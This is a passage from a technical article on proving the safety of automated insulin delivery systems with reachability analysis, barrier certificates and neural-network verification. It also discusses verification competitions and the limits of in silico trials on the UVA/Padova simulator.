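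In 1995 Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya found an algorithm that can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable in a restricted class of hybrid automata. In this class, every variable changes at a rate within set bounds and gets a new value whenever those bounds change. Slightly looser rules make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives a correct yes or no for every automaton of that kind. This is because these automata can imitate a general-purpose computer, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Kushner and colleagues cite this limit, known as the halting problem, as the reason nobody can build a perfect verifier.

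The result concerns whole classes of automata, so it doesn't stop engineers from proving that one particular loop is safe, even for all time. It also relies on an unlimited number of switches. A time limit alone doesn't rule these out, because some automata can switch faster and faster within a fixed time. But an insulin controller switches only when it receives a reading, and twelve hours contain 144 readings, so it can't make the unlimited switches needed to imitate a computer.

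Over bounded time, the remaining difficulties are mostly computing time and accuracy. Five possible rates at each of 144 readings give about 10^100 sequences, although most can never occur. The equations that model the patient also rarely have exact solutions, so the tools have to compute bounds that contain them.

### One cycle with a neural controller

Suppose a neural network chooses the insulin rate. The computation begins with a shape, such as a box, that contains every starting state. Adding the sensor error gives every reading that the network might receive. A bounding method then computes a range of doses for this set of readings, usually as two linear functions of the reading that enclose the network's true output.

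Next, the tool solves the patient's equations for all these states and doses at once and encloses everything that could happen in the following five minutes. Enclosing only the state at the end isn't enough, because glucose could cross a limit and return in between. If the enclosure misses the unsafe set, the end state becomes the starting set for the next cycle. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write this as

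R(k+1) = F(R(k)), with R(0) the starting set

where F is one full cycle of the loop, controller included, and R(k) is the reach set after k cycles.

The state also has to include any past data the controller uses. A network that uses the last two hours of readings adds 24 variables to the nine or so that describe the patient, because each old reading affects the next dose.

Computing the exact reach set is generally intractable for nonlinear systems, as Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the exact one. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach them.

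Proving danger requires a concrete run that enters the unsafe set. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes it with rigorous bounds, because ordinary simulation contains numerical error. It attempts a proof of safety only if no run fails. The result can still be inconclusive if the simulations find no violation and the over-approximation is too large for a proof. A confirmed violation shows danger in the model, but not necessarily for the person.

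### Why the computed set can grow while the true one shrinks

A loop with one variable is enough to show how over-approximation goes wrong. Let x be the gap between glucose and a target of 110 mg/dL, and suppose each cycle closes 30% of it:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.3x(k)

A person starts between 30 and 40 mg/dL above target. One cycle shrinks every gap to 0.7 of its size, so the true range afterward is 21 to 28 mg/dL above target.

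Simple interval arithmetic gives a different answer because it treats the two terms on the right as independent. The smallest possible result is then 30 − 0.3 · 40 = 18 and the largest is 40 − 0.3 · 30 = 31. The width grows from 10 to 13, although it should fall to 7. Each cycle multiplies the computed width by 1.3 and the true width by 0.7. After 12 cycles, or one hour, the computed width is about 233 mg/dL and the true width is 0.14 mg/dL.

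By then, true glucose is within 1 mg/dL of the target, but the computed range runs from −6 to 227 mg/dL. After nine cycles, the lower end of the computed range drops below 70 mg/dL, so the tool can no longer rule out hypoglycaemia, even though this loop brings everyone smoothly to target.

The same thing happens with a neural controller if the tool first computes the full range of possible doses and then applies all of it to every state. In the computation, a person at 80 mg/dL then receives the dose meant for someone at 200. Everett and colleagues call the result excessively conservative, since no sensible controller would use both extremes of its range in every state. Jafarpour and colleagues also warn that simply connecting a good network verifier to a good reachability tool can lose the relation between state and dose.

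Tracking which terms share the same unknown fixes this. The starting gap can be written as x = 35 + 5e, where e is between −1 and 1. Then 0.3x is 10.5 + 1.5e, with the same e, and subtracting this from x gives 24.5 + 3.5e, whose exact range is 21 to 28. A zonotope extends the idea to many variables. It is a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. A Taylor model uses a polynomial in the unknowns, plus an interval that covers what the polynomial leaves out.

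For linear equations the zonotope introduces no error at all. But the minimal model multiplies insulin's action by glucose, and that causes trouble. Suppose glucose is G = 150 + 10a and the action of insulin is X = 0.010 + 0.002b per minute, with a and b between −1 and 1. Their product is

X · G = 1.5 + 0.1a + 0.3b + 0.02ab

A zonotope cannot represent the last term, so it replaces ab with a new unknown unrelated to a or b. This is the mistake of the interval example on a smaller scale. A Taylor model can keep ab, but the next cycle produces products of products, so the tool has to cut off the polynomial at some degree and move the rest into the interval.

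Neural networks introduce a similar error. Many use units that output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. If the tool can show that a unit's input is always positor always negative, it can treat the unit as linear, which adds no error. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the tool may bound the output from above by a straight line that rises from 0 to 1 over that range. At an input of zero, the line gives 0.5, but the true output is 0.

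These errors shrink quickly as the starting set gets smaller. Halving the ranges of both G and X in the example reduces the troublesome term from 0.02 to 0.005. Tools therefore split the starting set into pieces and process each one separately. Everett and colleagues combined splitting with a faster bounding method and reduced the excess size of the computed sets tenfold in half the computing time of an earlier method, although they assume the controlled system has linear dynamics. Splitting takes more computation in higher dimensions, because halving the range of each of nine variables just once gives 512 pieces.

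Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids much of this error because it aims to compute the exact reachable set rather than a simpler shape around it. For every state and time, it computes how close the system would come to failure under the worst possible disturbance. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply it to an aircraft on a taxiway and to a rover with a neural controller. When a neural controller is too complex for the exact calculation, though, they bound its output first, which brings back some of the error. The standard method also works on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it runs to a fixed end time.

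*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that approximation error accumulates at every control step, so a controller that acts more often can be harder to verify, even though it usually controls better. A 12-hour night has 48 steps if the controller doses every 15 minutes and 144 if it doses every five.

The computed set doesn't have to grow forever. If the loop shrinks the set's width to 0.7 of its size each cycle and the approximation adds 1 mg/dL, the width settles at about 3.3 mg/dL. The set stays bounded when the loop pulls different runs together faster than the tool's errors push the bounds apart. Insulin's delay makes it harder for the loop to do this.

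### What researchers have proved about insulin controllers

Before Chen and colleagues, another group studied a PID controller meant for use during surgery. They used dReal, a solver that checks nonlinear constraints exhaustively, and found ranges of patient parameters and controller settings for which the controller was provably safe. Chen and colleagues considered the study an important proof of concept, but it left out meals and sensor noise, which they noted are common causes of failure.

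For their own proof, they used a modified version of Flow*, a tool that computes reach sets with Taylor models. The modified version handles switches at fixed times more efficiently and merges sets that cover the same stretch of time. Merging keeps the number of switching sequences manageable but makes the resulting set somewhat larger. They report that the modified tool completed the verification and that each run took less than half an hour.

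The proof is a considerable achievement because it covers every sequence of sensor errors up to 10 mg/dL. Even if each of the 144 readings were wrong by exactly +10 or −10 mg/dL, there would be about 2 × 10^43 sequences, and simulation could test only a tiny fraction of them. Chen and colleagues note that real sensor errors change more smoothly from one reading to the next, so the proof covers more error sequences than it needs to.

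The proof is narrower in other ways. The model uses one published set of patient parameters, so the proof covers one virtual person with fixed insulin sensitivity. The model also omits exercise and the hormones that raise glucose during a low. The controller can't accept a manual meal dose. Its designers offer it as a test problem for verification tools, not for treatment. They also exclude sensor faults larger than 10 mg/dL, reasonably arguing that no algorithm can perform well when its readings are badly wrong, but a wearer will encounter faulty sensors over the years.

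The original equations for digestion were awkward for the tool, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with a fitted curve. For a meal with D grams of carbohydrate, the curve stays within about 0.03D of the original. They describe this difference as tiny, but the curve peaks at only about 0.10D, so the error can approach 30% of the peak. They acknowledge that a rigorous proof for the original equations would have to include this error. They left it out because those equations only approximate laboratory measurements. This may be sensible, but it means that the proof applies only to the fitted curve.

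Repeating the proof for one night also does not give a proof for a year. It would if every night ended in a state that met the proof's starting conditions for the next. But the property at waking allows glucose from 70 to 180, while the proof assumes 120 to 160 at the start of the night. The proof does not cover the day in between either, with its meals, manual doses and exercise.

Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, accounted for differences between patients by fitting models to each person's data. They had records from nearly 50 people, with 40 nights each. For each person, they fitted several linear equations that predict future glucose from past glucose and insulin on board, with an error interval around each prediction. They then used an optimisation program to find the highest and lowest glucose that a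 published PID controller could produce at each five-minute step. Glucose before the start could be anywhere from 70 to 180 mg/dL, and insulin on board from 0.5 to 4 units. The review by Kushner and colleagues describes the method in detail.

All possible runs converged to a good range for some people but not for others. The failures came from a rule of thumb that sets the controller's main gain to the person's daily insulin divided by 135. With a new rule, the share of time in range rose from 14.8% to 84.8%, and time below 70 fell from 85.1% to 15.2%. These figures can't describe ordinary nights, since a pump that left people low 85% of the time would not stay in use. They probably reflect worst cases in the models. The comparison is still useful because it identified people for whom the standard setting was unsuitable before anyone tried it on them. The bounds hold only while the person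 keeps responding as they did during the recorded nights.

None of these proofs involves a neural controller. Verifying a network that only predicts glucose is a separate and easier problem, because the network's output does not affect its later inputs.

Kushner and colleagues write that formal methods had remained mostly irrelevant to the development of insulin controllers, and that methods for data-driven patient models could handle only simple linear models. They also see a gap in explaining results to engineers and clinicians, who need to know both that a violation can happen and why.

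### The 2026 competition for neural control

Tools for verifying loops with neural controllers have improved since then, and an annual competition called ARCH-COMP compares them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of its neural-control category, in which the organisers ran four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the same 12 test problems as the year before. They used the same hardware for all the tools and did not rank them.

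The test problems are short. Dividing each horizon by the time between control decisions gives the number of cycles, which allows a rough comparison with insulin delivery:

| Problem | State variables | Horizon | Control cycles | The same number of five-minute cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 4 h 10 min |
| Cart with a rotating weight, first task | 4 | 20 s | 20 | 1 h 40 min |
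| Cart with a rotating weight, second task | 4 | 5 s | 10 | 50 min |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 4 h 10 min |
| Insulin controller of Chen and colleagues (no network) | up to 9 | 12 h | 144 | 12 h |

So the horizons are less modest than they look in seconds, but they still amount to a few hours of insulin delivery.

The starting sets are also small. The unicycle has to travel about ten units, and each coordinate of its starting position is assumed to be known to within 0.05. Its only disturbance is an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. A verifier for insulin would have to allow for a 40 mg/dL spread in glucose, an uncertain meal and a noisy sensor.

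The body is harder to handle in verification than the network, because it has many variables, long delays and parameters that nobody can measure directly. The size of the network may not be the main obstacle. The unicycle's controller has 500 units in one layer, and the developers of CROWN-Reach say their method for bounding networks runs on graphics processors and can scale to very large ones.

immrax supports only controllers that act continuously, so its developers ran the problems without the pause between decisions, which complicates comparison with the other tools. Omitting the pause would matter for insulin delivery, because between readings the pump continues at a rate chosen for the glucose level several minutes earlier.

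### Proofs without a time limit

Proving the loop safe for all time requires an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside, because a proof can't follow endless cycles one by one. If the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever. Engineers only have to check that a single cycle from each state in the set keeps the loop inside it.

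The toy loop has a simple one. Add a disturbance d to each cycle, for food, activity and everything else:

x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + d

Suppose glucose must stay within 40 mg/dL of the target, between 70 and 150. If a cycle starts in that range, the controller's correction brings glucose to within 28 mg/dL of the target. The loop therefore stays in range as long as d never exceeds 12 mg/dL in either direction. This holds for any number of cycles, because each cycle ends in the range where the next must start.

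A barrier certificate expresses the same idea with a function B of the state. B must be zero or negative for every starting state and positive for every unsafe one, and no allowed run may take B from zero or below to positive. For smooth equations, it is enough for B to be falling wherever it equals zero, whatever the disturbance. In the toy loop, B(x) = x² − 1600 works because it is positive exactly when the gap exceeds 40.

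The certificate depends on the bounds assumed for the patient. If insulin sensitivity halves, the same correction closes 15% of the gap instead of 30%. The gap after one cycle can then reach 0.85 · 40 + 12 = 46, which puts glucose at 64 mg/dL, so the certificate no longer holds.

Engineers can allow for changes in a patient's insulin sensitivity by proving safety over a wider range of sensitivities. If the proof has to cover a tripling of insulin need, a correction may have only a third of its usual effect and close just 10% of the gap between glucose and its target. The largest disturbance the proof covers then falls from 12 to 4 mg/dL per cycle. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate that raises glucose by 240 mg/dL, evenly over three hours, adds 6.7 mg/dL per cycle. The narrower proof covers this meal for a patient whose sensitivity stays the same, but the proof that allows for the change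 does not.

Such a proof holds however quickly sensitivity changes, as long as it stays within the bounds, because the check for each cycle allows any value within them. But nobody can state reliable bounds for a child's next twenty years, which may include puberty, steroid treatment and pregnancy. If the bounds are wide enough to cover these changes, no certificate may exist.

The toy controller can raise glucose as easily as it lowers it, whereas a real insulin controller can only withhold insulin and wait for glucose to rise. An invariant for a real loop also has to include insulin on board. A person at 140 mg/dL with six active units and no food in the gut is heading for a dangerous low, so the invariant must exclude that state even though the glucose reading is fine. A wearer can leave almost any such invariant set by taking a single meal dose for food they don't eat, so the proof has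 to assume a limit on manual doses or the device has to enforce one.

Finding a certificate is difficult even for machines that behave more predictably. Lin and colleagues review control barrier functions, a type of certificate that the controller uses while running to stay inside the safe set. Some of these functions that allow for errors in the estimated state exist only if those errors are small enough. Constructing a barrier function and guaranteeing that the controller can always satisfy it remain open problems in general.

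ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use another method to cover unlimited time. They divide the possible states into cells, compute which cells the system can reach from each cell in one step, and follow these links until no new cells appear. The resulting set of cells covers every future step. Their example, an aircraft steering along a taxiway by camera, has only two state variables. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 100 cells for the aircraft but a billion for a patient model with nine variables, before counting any values the controller stores.

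### The case for formal methods

These limits apply to proofs about the whole loop, but proofs about the software alone can stay valid for much longer. Kushner and colleagues list, as a basic requirement, that an algorithm must not make a bad situation worse, for example by failing to shut off the pump during hypoglycaemia. Engineers could aim to prove that the code commands zero insulin for every reading below 70 mg/dL, whatever came before. Such a proof needs no model of the patient, so it remains valid as the patient changes, provided the code stays the same and the hardware executes it correctly. Glucose may still fall because of insulin delivered earlier, but the software won't command more insulin while readings are below 70 mg/dL.

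Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), argue more broadly for formal verification of artificial organs, among which they count insulin pumps. They argue that tests reach only the failures that someone anticipated, while a proof covers every execution that the specification allows, and a failed proof can yield the exact sequence of inputs that causes the failure. Other industries provide good precedents. The developers of the control software for driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro proved its logic mathematically, dropped unit testing, and report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Before NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of its control software found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed.

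These precedents support proofs about software, because a train's control logic does not have to predict how a body will respond to a drug. The paper also proposes verifying the loop against a model of the patient, but it presents no such proof for any device.

Its authors also have a commercial interest. They include two co-founders of Assurea, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, and employees of the device makers Fresenius Medical Care and Baxter. At one point they promise "a device that will never compromise a patient's life", but no proof can guarantee this.

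Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that a proof holds only for the properties written down, under the assumptions recorded, and only as far as any model matches the real code. They propose recording those assumptions in a register during planning and, once the device is in service, monitoring the ones that no proof could establish. For an insulin loop, the register would have to include the assumptions about the patient.

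## What does verifying the neural network alone establish?

The body is the hardest part of a whole-loop proof, so some researchers leave it out and verify the network by itself. A glucose predictor takes recent readings, doses and meals and returns a few future glucose values. The verifier tries to prove that every input in a set of possible inputs gives an output with a stated property. This needs no equations for the patient, and errors can't build up from cycle to cycle. But a prediction affects the patient only when the controller turns it into a dose, so engineers need a further argument to connect the two.

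### Splitting the proof in two

The usual argument is assume-guarantee reasoning. Write G for the glucose that will occur in half an hour and Ĝ for the network's prediction. The proof then has two halves:

- If |Ĝ − G| ≤ ε for every prediction, the dosing algorithm is safe.
- |Ĝ − G| ≤ ε for every prediction.

If both are true, the loop is safe. The split lets engineers who replace the network redo only the second half. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, adds a check that each component's guarantees satisfy the next component's assumptions.

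That check can fail in several ways. Most basically, G depends on the patient, so a verifier given only the network can't prove the second half. It can prove that predictions look plausible, for example that they never jump by 100 mg/dL in five minutes. Evidence of accuracy has to come from data, but tests usually report the average error, and the dosing algorithm needs a limit on the largest error.

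Suppose the algorithm suspends insulin when predicted glucose falls below a threshold. If predictions are never wrong by more than 15 mg/dL, a threshold of 85 catches every case in which glucose would fall below 70. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a dose-screening program that uses this kind of margin, penalising doses whose predicted glucose crosses limits stricter than 70 and 180 mg/dL. Engineers can't work out how wide the margin should be from an average error.

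Even perfect 30-minute predictions would not show the low blood glucose that a dose causes two hours later. The predictions also depend on when people took insulin in the training data. In most records, large doses accompany meals, so glucose often rises after insulin. A network can learn from this that insulin raises glucose, and it will still predict well as long as doses and meals arrive together. But it would predict the wrong effect if a controller used it to choose a correction dose without food.

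### An accurate predictor that failed every physiological property

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues applied this split to automated insulin delivery in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). They built an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. They worked out only the predictor half and assumed that the dosing half's requirements had been adequately examined with medical experts. They left the predictor's integration into the device for later.

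Their data came from Simglucose, a program that simulates people with type 1 diabetes. They ran 30 virtual patients for 40 days each, then removed ten whose simulated glucose had gone negative. The network had layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons. It used an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data (36 inputs) to predict glucose at six points over the next 30 minutes. Its root mean square error was 3.03 mg/dL, below the researchers' limit of 12 mg/dL.

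They also wrote eight physiological requirements, for example that glucose rises after meals, falls with insulin, and changes no faster than the body allows. They had to drop the one about exercise because the simulated data contained none, so the evidence does not cover exercise. Every remaining requirement failed the first check, in which each input could vary between its lowest and highest value in the data and the thresholds, such as a change of 40 mg/dL in five minutes, came from the literature.

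The simulated data help explain how a network can have a small error and still fail every property. Glucose was in range in 99.75% of the data, above range in 0.14% and below range in 0.11%. The simulated patients were out of range for less than four minutes a day, compared with about five hours for the Polish children described earlier.

A root mean square error averages the squared errors before taking the root, so rare cases count for little. If the test data had the same mix and every in-range prediction was perfect, the error on the other 0.25% could be

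3.03 / √0.0025 = 3.03 / 0.05 ≈ 61 mg/dL

By the same calculation, a network off by 240 mg/dL at every high and low reading could still meet the limit of 12. The actual errors were probably much smaller, but the test could not rule out large errors at those readings, where they matter most.

The verifier also checks inputs that no patient produces, such as the largest recorded dose at every step for an hour. Some of the violations it finds may therefore involve patient histories that can't occur. The paper gives no counterexamples, so we can't tell how many of the violations would matter to a patient.

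### Narrower ranges and a second network

The researchers then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds until some properties held. They also tried a larger network, with layers of 128, 64 and 6 neurons. The paper lists these results:

| Predicted glucose must | Readings covered (mg/dL) | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| change by at most 20 per step | 130–180 | holds | holds |
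| change by at most 20 per step | 109–180 | holds | holds, after 16 days |
| be at most 230 after insulin an hour ago | 212–230 | fails | holds |
| be at most 230 after insulin just now | 211–220 | holds | holds |
| be below 220 after insulin just now | 212–222 | holds | fails |
| exceed 210 after a meal just now | exactly 180 | fails | holds |
| exceed 200 after a meal just now | exactly 180 | holds | holds |
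| exceed 200 after a meal just now | 180–183 | fails | holds |

The verdict differs between the networks in four of the eight rows, although Bagheri and colleagues found that networks of different sizes had very similar average errors. Each network therefore needs its own proof, even if it scores the same in tests as one already verified.

The proofs about rate of change are the most substantial, because they allow for variation in insulin and meals as well as glucose. Some of the others cover very little. For the small network, the last property holds when every reading is exactly 180 mg/dL but fails once readings can be as high as 183, a difference smaller than ordinary sensor error. With every reading at 180, all 36 inputs are fixed, so running the network once would establish as much as the proof. No row includes a reading below 109 mg/dL, so none of these proofs covers someone already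 close to hypoglycaemia.

The 16-day proof shows how verification takes more work as the network grows. If each hidden unit can be either on or off, the small network's 16 units allow at most 65,536 combinations, while the large network's 192 allow about 6 × 10^57. Verifiers rule out most of these in groups, but a wider input range leaves more of them to check.

### What if the property is wrong?

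Bagheri and colleagues chose the thresholds by "try and test" and acknowledge that physicians' advice is needed to set them. A threshold adjusted until the proof succeeds reflects the network's behavior more than the patient's physiology.

Several formulas also don't match the requirements they stand for. One requirement concerns the delay before insulin lowers glucose, and another the time at which insulin in the blood peaks. Bagheri and colleagues give both the same formula, which requires the first five predictions after a dose to lie outside 70 to 180 mg/dL and the sixth to lie inside. The network has no output for insulin in the blood, so the formula can't express the second requirement. A patient whose glucose stays at 120 mg/dL after a dose would violate the formula, although this is an excellent result.

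Any change in glucose, including a fall, satisfies the formula for "glucose rises after a meal". The rate-of-change formula limits the change between consecutive readings and between consecutive predictions, but not between the last reading and the first prediction. If the last reading is 120, a network could predict a constant 220 and still satisfy this formula.

The formula for insulin's effect requires some prediction after a dose to be below a threshold. A person whose glucose is already low meets it easily, even if the network has learned that insulin raises glucose. A better property compares two inputs with the same history except for the insulin:

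if In′ ≥ In, then Ĝ′ ≤ Ĝ

Some properties in the table may be false for real people. If a person's glucose rises from 212 to 222 over an hour and they then take insulin, their glucose may well be above 220 half an hour later. The insulin has barely started to work by then, so the network that failed this property may have been the better one.

A proof of a doubtful property is weak evidence of safety, but attempting it can help developers find faults. The verification failures gave the researchers reason to doubt that a network with an error of 3 mg/dL had learned how the body works. For a safety argument, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) recommends starting from the safety property of the whole system and deriving what the network must satisfy. An engineer would then identify which prediction errors could lead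 to a dangerous dose and choose the network properties to verify accordingly.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since that experiment. Eight teams entered the annual verification competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

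One set of problems uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters, roughly as many as the larger glucose network, but only five inputs. Three tools decided all 186 properties, with a limit of about two minutes per property. Networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time are a closer match. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and seven tools decided all 62 properties. Many of these properties let only a few inputs vary around one recorded case, so they are narrower than a property that covers every plausible hour of glucose readings. Even so, 16 days is probably no longer a fair estimate for a small predictor.

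The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the network's properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

Results are weaker for transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh parts of the input against each other. On the competition's set of small image transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, with 100 seconds allowed for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the set can't be used to check whether a tool wrongly reports proofs.

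Recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, are often used for data such as glucose readings. In 2022 Bagheri and colleagues knew of no verifier that could check a broad range of properties on them. The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV now list support for recurrent networks, but the competition's overview of its networks includes none, so it provides no evidence of how well these tools verify them.

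A verifier is also software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 58 answers from nnenum, the main tool in the glucose experiment, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. All but four came from one set of sentence-classification problems. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second in the competition. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a pump's processor rounds every result. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other programs can check, which would reduce the need to trust any one tool.

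### Comparing networks and training them to obey

In 2026, the competition adopted a new specification format that can express properties comparing several runs of a network. Engineers can now state directly that more insulin must not raise predicted glucose, but ordinary training can't be relied on to ensure this. The competition included 50 monotonicity properties for collision-avoidance networks (more of one input must never move the output the wrong way), and four tools disproved all 50.

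Conformance checks compare a network with known laws or with another network. Bagheri and colleagues cite a 2019 study that compared the output ranges of two identical glucose networks whose inputs differed slightly. A new set of 50 properties in the 2026 competition appears from its name to compare pairs of collision-avoidance networks. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the properties and disproved the other four.

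Such checks would suit AIDANET, the insulin controller with the shrunken network. A conformance proof could bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs for every input in a stated range, including rare inputs that did not occur in the week-long pilot. It would not show that the old network's doses were safe.

Developers can also include the property in training. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* describes Vehicle, a language in which engineers write a specification once. A compiler turns it into a training penalty for violations, queries for a verifier, and code for a proof about the whole system. The penalty only encourages the network to comply, so engineers still have to verify the trained network.

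This kind of training can reduce accuracy in image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to keep its answer when every pixel changes slightly. It classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove this stability for 66.04%. For a network trained to tolerate changes four times as large, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. These numbers don't apply to glucose prediction, but a glucose predictor might also lose some accuracy in exchange for properties that engineers can prove.

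A proof about a network can sometimes cover treatment of unlimited length. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural controller for antibiotic dosing on synthetic data that imitates clinicians' decisions. They verified a property of the network that implies automated dosing never takes the drug above its safe range, however long treatment lasts.

In a simplified version, let c be the drug's concentration before a dose, L the upper limit and r the rise that the dose causes. If the network always chooses a dose with r ≤ L − c, the concentration after the dose is at most L. Between doses the body only removes the drug, so the range up to L is an invariant. This requires a correct value for c and an accurate estimate of r, but no forecast of meals or exercise.

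An insulin controller could keep insulin on board below a fixed limit in the same way, but the danger is low glucose, and no fixed amount of insulin is safe in every situation. Three units of active insulin may suit someone who has just eaten but cause severe hypoglycemia in someone who hasn't.

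## What does simulation test, and what does it leave out?

Because a safe dose depends so much on the situation, engineers test a controller in an in silico trial, on many simulated people, meals and starting glucose levels, before anyone wears it. Each run follows a single glucose curve, so the trial avoids the growing bounds that limit proofs. It can also use the controller's actual software. Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022) credit simulation with cutting the time between a first design and human testing from years to months in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*.

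### The UVA/Padova simulator

The most widely used simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* divides it into four parts: a patient, a glucose sensor with errors, a controller and an insulin pump. Researchers insert their own algorithm as the controller and choose the meals.

The patient is a set of differential equations that track glucose and insulin as they enter, move through and leave the body. In outline, the two equations for glucose are

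dGp/dt = Ra + P − B − E − k₁ · Gp + k₂ · Gt

dGt/dt = k₁ · Gp − k₂ · Gt − U

Gp is the glucose in the blood and Gt the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle, and the terms with k₁ and k₂ describe the movement of glucose between them. Ra is again the glucose arriving from a meal. P is the liver's production, B the steady use by the brain and nerves, and E the loss through the kidneys, which is zero until glucose passes a threshold of about 180 mg/dL. U is the uptake by tissues that need insulin. After a delay, insulin lowers P and raises U. Further equations describe how food moves through the gut and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood. The model has ten state variables in all (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2017, *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*).

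A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in these equations. The developers created 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by drawing values from a joint distribution, which preserves the correlations between values in real people. The sensor and pump models imitate commercial devices, including faults such as sensor drift and infusion delays.

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* recounts that in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for closed-loop insulin control. The simulator doesn't replace human trials, and the FDA's decision provides little evidence about use over many years, which animal trials would not have tested either.

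### What later versions added

According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019), the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia. The 2013 version therefore changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added the body's own glucagon. It also revised the settings that convert carbohydrate and high glucose readings into insulin doses.

In both versions, a given meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes how the 2017 version corrected this by letting insulin sensitivity vary over the day and adding the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. That version also has more types of insulin and a new model of sensor error. Researchers later added long-acting insulins for people who inject instead of wearing a pump. *In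 Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, for example, added degludec.

Many studies, however, use an older or different version of the simulator. The commercial version 3.2 has about 30 virtual patients and keeps insulin sensitivity constant through the day. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* uses it and acknowledges that this can limit what simulations with several meals show. Other studies use an open-source Python version. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the commercial program accepts only algorithms built inside a particular MATLAB tool. Papers that use the Python version often cite the FDA's acceptance, but the FDA accepted the original. The Python version also produced Bagheri and colleagues' virtual patients with negative glucose.

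The simulator does not model physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say the 2013 version includes exercise, but Resalat and colleagues do not list it among that version's additions. Without exercise, the simulator can't reproduce the corner case of a hard run straight after a meal. Resalat and colleagues built a separate simulator that includes aerobic exercise.

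None of the additions described above covers infections, stress or steroid treatment. They also don't make a patient change over the years, so a virtual adolescent is the same in the tenth simulated year as in the first. Researchers who need a patient with different physiology have to alter the conditions themselves. Colmegna and colleagues describe a team that adapted a controller for pregnancy by testing it on the simulator's ordinary virtual adults, under conditions chosen to mimic the stages of pregnancy.

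Longer simulations are held back by the lack of a tested set of equations for how a patient changes over ten years, not by computing time. Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, simulated two days for one patient in about three minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. At that speed, simulating ten years would take less than four days.

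### The choice of virtual patients

Schmitzer and colleagues repeated an earlier simulation of AndroidAPS, an open-source controller that runs on a phone. They rewrote the algorithm in MATLAB, checked that its outputs matched the original's, and ran the same two-day meal plan. Median time in range was 82% in their simulation and 93% in the earlier one. For the four hours after meals, the figures were 71% and 90%.

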